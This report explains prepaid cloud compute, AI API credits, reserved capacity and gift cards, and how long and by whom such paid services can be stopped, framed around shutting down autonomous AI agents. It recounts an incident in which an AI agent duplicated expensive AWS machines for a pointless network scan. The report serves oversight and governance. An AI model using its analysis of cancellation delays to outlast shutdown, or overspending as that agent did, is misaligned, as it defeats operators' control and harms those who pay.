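# Prepaid Compute, Gift Cards and Decentralized GPU Markets: What Can Still Be Cancelled After Purchase

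## What prepayment changes, and who can still stop a paid service

Prepaid compute is computing power that a customer pays for before using it. The customer may load money into an account at a cloud company, sign up for a year of capacity, redeem a gift card, or deposit funds with a marketplace where owners of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models) rent their machines to strangers. Each arrangement has a tenant, the customer whose program runs on the rented machine, and a host, the party that physically controls it. Most tenants are people or companies, but software that can pay can also be a tenant.

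Prepayment is ordinary commercial practice, but it raises a question of control when the customer is a software agent, a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes today's agents as dependent on computing power and tools that a human operator supplies. Even an agent with its own money, it adds, stops when someone shuts down the only machine it runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the wallet lets the agent pay without human approval but doesn't prevent server operators from switching it off. Someone can therefore stop an agent by withdrawing the resources it runs on, without changing the program. Prepayment affects how long that takes and who can do it.

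### Letting a service lapse

Non-renewal means letting a service lapse when the paid period or the balance ends. Active cancellation means stopping the service, or freezing its means of payment, before then. This requires a person with the power to act who has found the right tenant. Non-renewal requires much less, because the service ends unless somebody continues it.

Gray and Cheriton (1989) gave this idea a precise form in *Leases*, which defined a lease as an agreement granting certain rights over property "for a limited period of time". In their case, a workstation keeps a copy of a file from a central server. The server grants it a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or drops off the network, it can't approve a change, so the server waits only until the lease expires and then makes the change.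 Shorter terms create more traffic because leases must be renewed more often. Gray and Cheriton estimated that, for an unshared file in their own system, a ten-second term needed about a tenth of the traffic of checking at every read, and that longer terms saved little more.

Security researchers now apply the same approach to agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent receives any permission beyond its baseline as a lease, lasting at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The issuer withdraws the permission at expiry whether or not the agent cooperates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a similar pairing of a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. Much existing software works differently. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers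 for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens. A static key generally works until someone revokes it.

Requiring regular payment can limit how long a service runs, much as an expiring credential does. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bills its customers monthly, and the 1 June 2026 version of its customer agreement lists unpaid fees among the grounds for suspension. Leafcloud, a smaller cloud provider, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that customers pay for one day or 30 days at a time, and can either delete a machine immediately or turn off automatic renewal and let it expire. If an operator goes bankrupt or loses interest, an agent may therefore keep running for perhaps a month under monthly billing,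 and for as little as a day under daily billing.

A prepaid balance, meaning money already paid to a seller or platform and not yet spent, removes that check for as long as it lasts. No bill goes unpaid, so the seller has no commercial reason to look at the account. Once the money is gone, the service can stop abruptly. According to Vast's *Billing* page, the GPU marketplace Vast.ai automatically stops a tenant's machines when the balance reaches zero. Under VESSL Cloud's *Credit exhaustion policy*, running workspaces pause immediately, and the company deletes them after 24 hours without new credit. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment*, customers who run out of credits and balances lose access to inference (running a trained model on request) until they add money. Such automatic stops are more certain than a stop after a missed monthly bill, when the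 seller still has to decide to act.

Automatic refills undo that second effect. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* gives the example of a customer whose card is charged $100 each time the balance falls below $30. Vast also charges saved cards, and it lets accounts with a spending history go briefly below zero. As long as the card works, the balance never runs out, so the power not to renew passes to the cardholder or the card's issuer, the company that keeps the record of what the card is worth, because either can stop the card.

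### Four things a buyer may hold

After paying, a buyer may hold a balance in someone's ledger, a contract for future service, a running machine, or a bearer asset. Different people can act on each, and an action on one often doesn't affect the others.

A ledger balance is an entry in a company's records. Vast.ai credits are one example, and the company updates the balance every few seconds as the tenant's machines use it. Because the seller keeps the record and the credit usually can't be spent anywhere else, the seller can make it temporarily worthless by locking the account. Escrow is a variation in which a third party holds the money and releases it as the host delivers the service. On Akash, a GPU marketplace that records its leases on a blockchain, software acts as the third party.

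A contract gives the buyer a promise. In cloud computing, the contract is usually a commitment to pay for a fixed amount of capacity over a term, often one or three years. AWS describes its version, the Reserved Instance, as "not physical instances, but rather a billing discount", which the customer applies to machines started separately. Letting the contract lapse doesn't stop those machines. They keep running at the ordinary on-demand price, according to AWS's *What happens when my Amazon EC2 Reserved Instance expires?* Contracts are also seldom prepaid in full. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, prices GPU rentals of three months and longer on the assumption that the buyer pays 25% in advance. The seller is then still owed the other 75% and has the usual remedies for default if the buyer stops paying.

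In the GPU markets, a lease is an agreement to run a tenant's program on a host's machine for an ongoing price. The host can stop the program by cutting the power or the network, whatever the payment records show, though doing so may break the contract. Police can also stop it by seizing the hardware, without the host's consent.

A bearer asset works for whoever holds it. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one type of access token, defines a bearer as any party in possession of the token, and possession is enough to gain access. Gift card codes work in much the same way. A closed-loop card is accepted by one seller or group, and an open-loop card is accepted across a payment network such as Visa. Possession also gives control of stablecoins, blockchain tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, because control of a crypto wallet depends on cryptographic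 keys and does not require a verified identity, according to Qu and colleagues. Bearer assets can still be revocable. A card's issuer can refuse it, and the company that issued an access token can cancel that token, but the issuer may not know who holds the asset and so may have no reason to cancel it.

A single purchase can pass through all of these. Somebody redeems a gift card for credit, spends part of the credit on reserved capacity, and starts a machine. Voiding the empty card doesn't affect the credit unless the seller also reverses the entry, and freezing the credit may leave the machine running until the next charge fails. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines a software version of this problem. A controller cancels an agent's task, revokes its access token and watches its process exit, but the agent has already reserved resources at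 a provider and placed a message in a queue. A remote worker can still pick up the message and use the reservation. In the paper's tests, runs that only cancelled the task accepted this late action, while runs that also placed a block at the provider's end refused it. The tests involved no live provider, so they support the logic of the argument but don't measure how commercial clouds behave.

### Grounds for acting

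The seller has the widest powers to stop a paid service, and they come from the contract. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS to liability. Material breach of the agreement and unpaid fees are also grounds for suspension. AWS may also end the agreement without giving a reason, with at least 30 days' notice.

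Regulators usually act through the companies that handle the four holdings and seldom touch the holdings themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries and points out that they already have this role. Laws on child sexual abuse material oblige them to detect and report it, and laws against terrorism and extremism may require them to restrict harmful content. AWS's terms let it terminate an account immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so the contract does not require officials to have a court order. Police can also go through the provider, or go directly to the hardware if the host will not help.

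### Stopping a service and refunding it

Refundability is a poor guide to whether somebody can stop a paid service, and charges can continue after the service stops. A customer suspended by AWS still owes any charges AWS bills for the suspension period. According to AWS's *How billing works with Reserved Instances*, if a company closes the account that bought a reservation, the account that pays the company's bills still owes the charges until the reservation expires.

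A tenant can also leave a machine running for weeks on refundable credit, because the right to a refund has no effect until someone claims it. Vast, for example, usually refunds unspent credit bought by card if the customer asks, but does not refund credit bought with cryptocurrency or credit already spent. Claiming a refund shortens the service because less money remains to pay for the machine. For anyone trying to stop an agent, the refund rules mainly determine who bears the loss.

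### How long the service runs

The effect of prepayment fits in a short formula. Let B be the balance and p the total price per hour of everything the tenant is running. Let D be the time it takes to notice a problem and identify the tenant, counted from the start of the service, and A the time a cancellation then needs to take effect. If nobody intervenes and nobody adds money, the running time T is

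T = B / p

and with active cancellation it is

T = the smaller of B / p and D + A.

Runpod, a GPU cloud, shows its customers the first of these on their billing page, as hours left at current spend.

At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, a balance of 5,000 dollars buys 2,500 GPU-hours, which is about 104 days on one GPU. On eight GPUs, the hourly price p is 16 dollars and the balance lasts 312.5 hours, or about 13 days. Market prices vary widely around 2 dollars. SemiAnalysis puts its composite index for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, at 2.82 dollars per GPU-hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median on-demand listing prices for November 2026 ranging from 1.06 dollars for older chips to 5.45 for the newest.

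| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 5,000 dollars | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 dollars (older chips, Sarı) | 4,717 | 197 days | 25 days |
| 1.60 dollars (chips of 2020 to 2023, Sarı) | 3,125 | 130 days | 16 days |
| 2.00 dollars (illustrative) | 2,500 | 104 days | 13 days |
| 2.82 dollars (H100, SemiAnalysis) | 1,773 | 74 days | 9 days |
| 5.45 dollars (newest chips, Sarı) | 917 | 38 days | 5 days |

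Actual running times will be somewhat shorter, because p includes charges beyond the GPU. Vast, for example, charges separately for storage and data traffic, and it continues to charge for storage while a machine is stopped.

At the illustrative price, if the seller needs two days to identify the tenant and one hour to shut the machine down, the service ends after 49 hours with nearly all the money unspent. If identification takes three weeks, the tenant with one GPU loses the last 83 days of service, but the tenant with eight GPUs ran out of money a week earlier, so cancelling that service achieves nothing. Both tenants bought the same amount of computing. A large prepaid balance can therefore mean a long service or a short, intense one, and only the long one leaves much time to intervene.

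D is usually the harder of the two delays to shorten. A seller with terms like those of AWS can suspend at once if it has good grounds, so A is close to zero. But first, someone has to notice a problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists leaked credentials and abnormal patterns of calls among the triggers for revoking an agent's access, and a seller who sees only GPU use and a falling balance may see neither. The seller must then connect the conduct to an account. Verifying the customer's identity before or during the service (KYC, "know your customer") can help with this, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips addresses identity rules for cloud customers. If the seller has no grounds to suspend and must give 30 days' notice, A is 30 days, and the tenant with eight GPUs will have spent the whole balance before the notice expires.

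Four questions follow for any computing power that someone has paid for in advance:

1. Who can cancel it: the seller, the issuer of the card or token, the host, or an authority acting through one of them?
2. On what ground can they do so, and does that ground require a breach, a legal order or only a notice period?
3. How fast does the cancellation take effect, counting the time needed to find the tenant, and is that sooner than the balance would run out?
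4. What does the buyer keep afterwards, whether money, unused credit, data or a bearer asset that still works elsewhere?

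## Reserved capacity at Amazon Web Services and prepaid credit at AI companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic publish their prepayment contracts, so anyone can look up their answers to those four questions. AWS lets customers commit to paying for one or three years of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell credit that a customer's software uses up with each request. None of the three makes refunds easy to get, and AWS and OpenAI also keep the right to stop a service the customer has paid for.

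### What an AWS commitment buys

AWS sells two main kinds of long-term commitment. A Reserved Instance lowers the hourly price of a particular type of virtual machine (an "instance"). A Savings Plan commits the customer to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years, and AWS (2024) advertises savings of up to 72% off the on-demand price. A company that commits to 10 dollars an hour for a year owes 87,600 dollars, including 240 dollars for each day it runs nothing.

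Customers can pay in three ways. All-upfront customers pay for the whole term at purchase. Partial-upfront customers pay part at purchase and the rest as a reduced hourly charge. No-upfront customers pay only the reduced hourly charge, but they owe it for every hour of the term, whether or not a machine is running. AWS bills them for this debt monthly, so they may still fail to pay.

An operator can't stop an agent by letting an AWS commitment expire, because the machines keep running after the commitment ends. Buying a commitment doesn't cap the agent's spending either, because AWS charges the on-demand price for any machines beyond the ones the commitment covers.

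A Capacity Block is closer to booking a machine in advance. The customer pays for GPU machines over a fixed period and can't cancel, change, transfer or resell the booking, or get any refund. AWS may shut the machines down without notice during the final 30 minutes, so the service does end with the paid period. Spot Instances, which are spare machines sold at a fluctuating price, involve no commitment by the customer and very little by AWS. AWS may stop them without notice when the price reaches the customer's maximum, and may also stop them when it needs the capacity.

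### Cancelling, reselling and refunds

Customers can't cancel a Savings Plan or a Reserved Instance. Under the AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026, they owe the charges for the full term "even if you terminate the Agreement", and in most circumstances AWS doesn't refund what they have paid. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists several later revisions to the AWS terms, the latest on 2 October 2026.

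The exceptions are narrow. In March 2024, AWS announced that customers could return a Savings Plan within seven days of buying it. This option isn't in the cancellation clause of the Service Terms, so it seems to be a product policy, which AWS could withdraw more easily than a contract term. A customer with a Reserved Instance for Windows or Red Hat Enterprise Linux may also end it and receive the unused share of the upfront fee if Microsoft or Red Hat raises its fees and AWS passes on the increase.

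Owners of some Reserved Instances can also sell them to other customers through an AWS marketplace. The reservation must have more than a month left, and AWS must have received the upfront payment, which for card purchases means waiting 30 days. Sellers register with AWS, provide tax details and receive the proceeds in a US bank account. AWS records the name and address of each buyer. It can limit the size or number of sales, hold back a transaction it suspects is fraudulent, and refuse a purchase if it thinks the buyer only wants to resell. Savings Plans can't be transferred.

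Unlike a gift card code, an AWS commitment can change hands under these rules only in AWS's records, and AWS knows both parties. The marketplace is also little help to a tenant who wants to turn unused capacity into cash quickly, because the waiting period after a purchase by card is as long as the notice AWS must give to end the whole agreement.

AWS owes money back when it ends the arrangement itself, provided that it does so "other than for cause". It then refunds the unused share of any upfront fee. The same applies if AWS withdraws a type of Reserved Instance or closes the whole pricing programme. Suppose a one-year reservation costs 12,000 dollars in total and the customer's relationship with AWS ends after four months. (The figures are illustrative and leave out the slightly larger discount for paying upfront.)

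| Payment option | Paid after four months | AWS ends the agreement without cause | The customer closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upfront | 12,000 dollars | AWS refunds 8,000 | No refund |
| Half upfront, then 500 a month | 8,000 dollars | AWS refunds 4,000 | No refund, and the customer still owes 4,000 |
| No upfront, 1,000 a month | 4,000 dollars | Nothing to refund | The customer still owes 8,000 |

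A customer who closes the account pays 8,000 dollars for eight unused months under any payment option. The option determines whether AWS already has that money or still has to collect it.

AWS keeps the upfront fee if it ends the agreement for cause, but the wording is less clear when a government has requested the termination. The clause that lets AWS terminate immediately to comply with the law or government requests appears under the heading "Termination for Cause". Unlike the neighbouring clauses on uncured breach and on customers whom AWS could suspend, it doesn't contain the words "for cause". A customer could therefore argue for a refund, and AWS could cite the heading in response, but the customer would lose the machines immediately either way.

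### What AWS promises in return

AWS commits to much less than the customer does. It can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, even in the first month of a three-year reservation. It may also terminate or replace individual machines because of failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements", and customers waive any right to possess the hardware. If a machine becomes unavailable, AWS's liability is limited to the service credits it offers (small reductions in the bill), and suspended customers don't receive these for the period of suspension. With a few exceptions, AWS's total liability can't exceed what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

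AWS promises longer notice, at least 12 months, before it discontinues an important feature that a customer is using, except in cases such as an emergency or a legal requirement. This gives customers time to rebuild their software, but it doesn't protect a customer whom AWS has decided to stop serving.

AWS can modify the Customer Agreement by posting a new version, which replaces earlier understandings, but Section 11.2 makes an exception for "prior commitments to purchase Services such as Amazon EC2 Reserved Instances". A customer therefore can't use newer terms to get out of a reservation. The Service Terms also take priority over the Customer Agreement where the two conflict, so the customer's right to close an account for any reason doesn't override the rule against cancelling commitments.

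AWS can still suspend a prepaid reservation, as it can any other service. The grounds include security risk, fraud, liability, breach and insolvency. If a company goes bankrupt or stops operating normally, AWS can suspend its account without waiting for a missed payment. It could therefore suspend the account of an agent that is still running after the business that started it has failed, but it would first have to learn of the bankruptcy.

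A customer who pays upfront to reserve a machine can still lose access to it over other unpaid bills. The reservation covers the machine's hours, but AWS still bills monthly for storage, data traffic and any additional machines. If the customer's card fails, AWS can charge any other valid payment method on the account. If that also fails, it can suspend everything, including the prepaid machine, even if the customer has paid for three years and owes only a small storage bill.

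In *Unexpected Billing, case unassigned after 4 days, need assistance with $2K refund*, a post on an AWS support forum, a startup founder describes using up 5,000 dollars of promotional credit around December. AWS then began billing the company directly, and it suspended the account in February over 1,717.65 dollars of unpaid charges. If this customer's unverified report is accurate, AWS continued service for about two months after the credit ran out. Vast.ai stops a tenant's machines at a zero balance, so it would have stopped the startup's machines in December.

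AWS also has a slower procedure for unlawful or infringing material. It notifies the customer, and if the customer hasn't removed the material within two business days, AWS may remove it or suspend the service. It can skip the notice if the material is illegal, threatens its services or is the subject of a government order.

A suspended customer still owes whatever AWS bills for the suspension period, but under Section 3.1 AWS may choose not to bill for that period unless it reinstates the account.

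What happens to a customer's data depends on why the relationship ended. If the customer leaves voluntarily or AWS gives 30 days' notice, AWS will not remove the data because of the termination for another 30 days, and it lets the customer retrieve the data if all bills are paid. Neither promise applies if AWS terminates for breach, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request. This could matter to an agent, because another copy may need its stored files and logs to continue the work elsewhere. An agent whose owner keeps no backup outside AWS could lose both its machine and its records in the same termination.

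### Prepaid credit for AI models

Many agents rent the model as well as the machine. The agent sends a request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model and deducts the price from the customer's credit. The customer has only a credit balance with the seller, not a machine or reserved capacity. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated on 1 January 2026, credits give the buyer no personal property right. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credits have no cash value.

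| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of purchased credit | One year after purchase, unless specified otherwise at purchase | One calendar year after Anthropic confirms or issues it |
| Refund | None, except where the law requires one | None |
| Transfer to someone else | Prohibited, and an attempt may cost the buyer the credit and the account | Prohibited |
| Customer closes the account | No specific rule in the credit terms | Credit expires and the customer can't recover it |
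| Automatic reloading | On by default when the customer sets up billing | Off until the customer activates it |

OpenAI's credit terms have no rule for customers who close their own accounts, but the credit is non-refundable, can't be transferred and works only with the service for which OpenAI issued it, so a customer who leaves with a balance probably loses it unless the law requires a refund. OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with their use of the service.

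OpenAI lists some exceptions to its no-refund rule for ChatGPT credits, including billing errors, confirmed unauthorised activity and account restrictions it imposed by mistake. The last exception helps customers whom OpenAI has wrongly cut off, but only after they have lost service.

Expiry after a year works as a form of non-renewal, which most cloud commitments lack. If an agent spends 2 dollars a day from 1,000 dollars of credit, it has 270 dollars left after 365 days. That credit then expires, and the agent can no longer call the model. Expiry doesn't affect an agent that uses up its credit within a year, and a new purchase starts a new year for the added credit. It therefore mainly stops slow or forgotten agents whose accounts nobody is topping up. One customer in *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports losing more than 1,000 dollars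 this way and quotes a support reply that OpenAI doesn't send notifications before credit expires. The operator of an agent that is still needed might therefore learn about the expiry only when the agent stops working.

OpenAI also limits how much a customer can prepay. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the minimum purchase is 5 dollars, and the maximum balance depends on a "trust tier" that reflects the account's usage and payment history. A new customer can't deposit enough to fund an agent for years, whatever the agent's rate of spending. This is an indirect check on the customer, since an account needs a record before it can hold a large balance.

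When a customer's prepaid credit runs out, OpenAI returns a billing error instead of the model's answer. This cutoff can be delayed, and usage that OpenAI processes in the meantime can push the balance below zero. OpenAI deducts the overrun from the next purchase and warns customers not to treat the balance as an instant spending limit.

The person who paid may also have some control. If a payment to OpenAI is disputed or refunded, OpenAI removes the equivalent credit from the account. A cardholder whose card someone else used to fund an agent can therefore reduce the agent's balance by disputing the charge, without knowing which account received the money. The cardholder has to notice the charge first, and the dispute can't recover computing the agent has already used.

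Cancelling credit stops only the requests that depend on it. If an agent's program runs on a rented server and calls a model at OpenAI, freezing the OpenAI balance cuts off the model but leaves the program running. The agent can continue if the operator has also bought credit from Anthropic and the program can switch to it. Shutting down the server would stop that copy of the agent whichever model it uses, but another copy with the same access key could still use the credit.

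### The 6,531-dollar bill

Billing afterwards has a different weakness, because nothing limits the spending until the seller or the customer notices it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the best-known recent example. Lan Tian participates in DN42, a volunteer-run network for practising the routing techniques used on the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request on the network's code-hosting site. The author identified itself as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and index the network, and gave a deadline of the following week, when the user's AWS access key would expire.

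The agent then proposed to scan a block of about 10^36 addresses every hour at a combined speed of 100 gigabits per second. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network (2026)*, a blog post written with AI assistance, quotes a volunteer's rough estimate that scanning a small part of that block would take about a thousand years. The agent had nonetheless started five large AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it also applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all the machines. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

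The volunteers may have caused some of the cost. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's model usage and AWS resources once its intentions seemed malicious. Participants gave it pointless calculations and sent it to a page of generated nonsense, which it recognised as such. An account with no spending limit is vulnerable to this because people who interact with the agent can add to the operator's bill at no cost to themselves.

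The operator stopped the agent after about a day, citing the cost and charges on a card. A 10 May email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as 6,531.30 dollars and included a request for donations in ether. The operator later reported that AWS had cut the bill by 71%, to 1,894 dollars.

The bill is plausible but unconfirmed, since both figures come from the operator and no invoice is public. Kelly notes on the blog of the software company Waxell that the original posts either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. The operator was also asking strangers for money, and so had a reason to overstate the loss, and at least one volunteer suspected a scam from the beginning. The agent's conduct on DN42 is better supported, since several people discussed it in the chat as it happened.

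If the account is accurate, two controls came too late. The first was the expiry date on the access key. The key was effectively a lease of the kind that security researchers recommend, but it lasted for days and the agent spent the money in one. Expiry also doesn't stop machines that the key has already started on AWS. The second control was the bill. AWS normally charges monthly, but its agreement allows earlier billing if it suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment. That clause might explain why the card was charged so soon, although none of the accounts gives AWS's reason. Without an early charge, the machines could have run until someone happened to look at the account.

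AWS's cost tools would probably not have helped much sooner. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use, and that AWS Budgets, which customers use to set spending alerts and automatic responses, relies on the same data. An automatic response may therefore come after the money is spent. InfoQ describes a second case in which attackers took access keys from a three-person agency's server and ran up $14,000 in one day on Bedrock, the AWS service for renting AI models. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who reported the case, blames it partly on the keys' broad permissions and partly on a 2025 change that made all Bedrock models available by default.

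Schmidt suggests monitoring the machines an agent starts rather than the money it spends. AWS records each machine launch in an activity log within minutes, so an alert on that log can reach the operator long before the cost appears. If an agent can spend thousands of dollars in a day, noticing a problem a few hours sooner makes a large difference to the bill. Customers can also set rules that prevent an account from launching expensive types of machine.

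If the agent ran up the 6,531 dollars, AWS had no obligation to reduce the charge, because account holders are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. In *Understanding unexpected charges*, AWS tells customers to appeal charges through AWS support, but AWS decides the outcome.

Prepayment would have limited the loss. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 6,531 dollars is about 272 dollars an hour. If the operator had deposited 500 dollars with a service that stops at zero, the machines would have shut down in under two hours without the operator having to notice anything. The loss would have been about 500 dollars plus any overrun. The same deposit would have kept an agent on a single 5-dollar server running for months, so prepayment does little to limit an agent that spends slowly.

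Automatic reloading removes much of this protection. OpenAI lets customers set a monthly limit on automatic reloads, but the limit is optional and doesn't cover credit bought manually. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who turns on reloading authorises repeated charges until they turn it off. The operator may again learn about the cost from a card statement.

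## Gift cards and prepaid payment cards

A card statement can warn an operator about an agent's spending, but nobody receives a statement for a gift card or for some prepaid cards. A buyer pays once, and whoever has the number can then spend the money. Companies still keep a record of each card, and at any time at least one of them can make it unusable.

### From activation to a running machine

A closed-loop gift card on a shop's rack has a number but no value. When a customer buys it, the till sends the number to the issuer, or to a processor that keeps the issuer's records, and the issuer activates the card by opening a balance. The issuer can cancel unsold cards in bulk. The shop can often reverse an activation for a short time, for instance if the customer's payment fails.

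Once active, the card is a bearer asset. The issuer's ledger connects a number to an amount and usually doesn't contain the holder's name, but it may contain much other information. *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2011), the American rule on prepaid cards from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), notes that the magnetic stripe lets merchants track a card's remaining balance, the holder's purchases and demographic data. The issuer can block a card by changing its entry in the ledger, but it usually learns which entry to change from the buyer, who still has the receipt.

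Many online sellers then ask the holder to enter the code in an account. The seller marks the code as used and adds the same amount to the account's credit. The power to cancel passes from the issuer to the seller, which can suspend the account just as AWS and OpenAI can suspend theirs. The seller also knows more about the holder than the issuer did, because an account normally has an email address, login records and a purchase history. Some shops skip this stage and deduct each purchase directly from the card, so the issuer keeps control until the money is gone.

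Redemption also mixes money from different cards in one balance. Suppose a customer redeems three cards worth 100 dollars each and spends 250 dollars. If one of the cards turns out to be stolen, the seller can't recover the full 100 dollars from the balance, because only 50 remain. It has to lock the account, let the balance go below zero or absorb the loss.

Once a customer has bought a television with a gift card and taken it home, neither the card issuer nor the seller can cancel the purchase. A seller of computing delivers it hour by hour, so it can still switch the machine off at any time, just as if the customer had paid by bank transfer. The only difference with a gift card is that the seller knows less about who the customer is, so it takes longer to find the right person or account.

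| Stage | Who keeps the record | Who can void the value | What the holder keeps after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Issuer or its processor | Issuer or shop | A card without value |
| Active, not yet redeemed | Issuer or its processor | Issuer, if it knows the number | A dead number and perhaps a claim for a refund |
| Redeemed as account credit | Seller that holds the account | Seller | Whatever the credit has already bought |
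| Spent on a running machine | Seller | Seller, or the host if it is a different company | Data and results copied elsewhere |

### What the large clouds accept

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud normally charge a payment card or bank account, or invoice larger customers. Retail gift cards don't appear to be an ordinary way to pay any of them. The cards that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell in shops pay for consumer products, including games and apps, and the companies run those businesses under separate terms from their clouds. The closest cloud equivalent is promotional credit, like the 5,000 dollars in the startup founder's forum post. The cloud company issues that credit to an existing customer account, so it controls the ledger from the beginning.

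Cloud providers that bill after use also have a practical reason to want a card linked to a person. A gift card with 100 dollars on it can't cover a bill of 6,531 dollars, and the provider would have nobody to pursue for the rest.

Gift cards therefore matter more for smaller sellers of computing, especially those that issue their own cards. Such a seller both issues the card and holds the account, so it can trace a code to the account that redeemed it without asking another company. A merchant that takes ordinary cards also accepts open-loop cards unless it chooses to refuse them, which it can do because the leading digits of a card number generally show whether the card is prepaid.

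### Recovering money after fraud

Fraud is the main reason people ask issuers to void gift cards. In a typical scam, a caller persuades the victim to buy cards and read out the numbers. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), advises victims to contact the card's issuer immediately, keep the card and receipt, ask for the money back, and then report the fraud to the FTC. Contacting the issuer first makes sense because the issuer, unlike the FTC, can block the card.

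The issuer can recover only money that is still on its own records. If nobody has used the card number, the issuer can block the card and refund the buyer or send a replacement. If the scammer has redeemed the card, the issuer can act only if it also runs the account that received the credit. Otherwise it has to ask the seller that runs the account, which may find that the credit is already gone. A set of best practices on the FTC's consumer site, written by a committee on scams against older adults with gift card sellers, processors and brands, lists redeeming a card for personal use as one of three ways to profit from stolen numbers. Even when the money is still there, a refund depends largely on the issuer's policy.

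The formula for running time applies here too, with B now the value of the card, p and A as before, and the detection time D counted from the card's purchase. Let R be the time between the purchase of the card and its redemption. If D + A is shorter than R, the issuer can recover all of B. If it is longer, the most that the seller can recover from the account is

B − p × (D + A − R)

and nothing once this falls to zero.

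Suppose a scammer redeems a 500-dollar card ten minutes after the victim buys it and uses the credit to rent one GPU at 2 dollars an hour. If the victim calls after two hours and the account is blocked immediately, the card is empty but the account still holds about 496 dollars. After two days, it holds about 404 dollars. With eight GPUs, the credit runs out in a little over 31 hours, so a call after two days recovers nothing. If the scammer spends the credit on something the seller delivers at once, even a call after two hours recovers nothing. The victim usually has much less time to act before redemption than after it, because the scammer has the card number as soon as the victim reads it out.

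American consumers reported losing $198.8 million to gift card fraud in the first three quarters of 2025, up about a quarter from $158.4 million in the same months of 2024, according to FTC data cited by EMARKETER. If losses continued at that pace in the last quarter, they reached about $265 million for the year. That is less than 2% of the $15.9 billion in total reported fraud losses given in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The article also quotes a caution, which applies to all these figures, that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses because many victims never report them.

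Sources disagree about how common gift cards are as a payment method in scams. EMARKETER calls them the most commonly reported method, with a share of more than one in four. That share resembles an older figure from the FTC's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do* (2021), which found that 26.6% of people who reported losing money to fraud between January 2018 and September 2021, and who named a payment method, had paid with gift or reload cards. The Spokesman-Review reports that the FTC found credit cards were the most frequent method in 2025, and that bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, caused the largest losses. EMARKETER probably repeated an outdated ranking. Among older adults, the committee's best practices rank gift cards second by number of reports and fourth by money lost.

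All of these cases involve a victim, so they apply only partly to software agents. An issuer blocks a card because somebody complains. An operator who buys a gift card honestly and gives the credit to an agent has no reason to complain, whatever the agent does later, and the issuer sees only an ordinary sale and redemption. Any reason to stop the agent has to come from its conduct on the seller's machines, which the issuer can't see.

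### Who can block an open-loop card

A prepaid card with a Visa or similar logo usually involves three companies. The issuer, often a bank, owes the money to the cardholder. The programme manager designs the product, puts its brand on the card and usually runs the app and customer service. The payment network connects issuers with merchants and sets the rules for both. A processor may also keep the records for the issuer.

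When a customer pays, the merchant's bank sends a request through the network to the issuer or its processor, which checks the balance and any blocks and replies within seconds. A refusal anywhere along this path stops the payment. The issuer can refuse one card, every card of one brand, or all the cards it has issued. The programme manager can usually block an individual card through the processor's system, but it can't keep a card working if the issuer has stopped it. The network can refuse to process any of an issuer's payments.

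FinCEN, the American regulator, first proposed to decide which of these companies was responsible by looking at the facts of each programme, using five signs of control. About 26 letters discussed this test. The industry largely objected that several companies shared these duties and that no single one would meet the test. Others pointed out that it would usually pick out the issuing bank, which already had its own rules. The final rule therefore lets the participants agree on one "provider", which registers with FinCEN and must be able to gather the records of all the others. If nobody registers, FinCEN picks the company with "principal oversight and control". One sign of that is "controlling or directing the appropriate party to initiate, freeze, or terminate prepaid access".

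Having a single provider helps investigators more than it helps someone trying to stop a payment. FinCEN wanted one because investigators would lose time and opportunities chasing records from company to company. The provider may not be the company that can block a card fastest, but it should know which company can.

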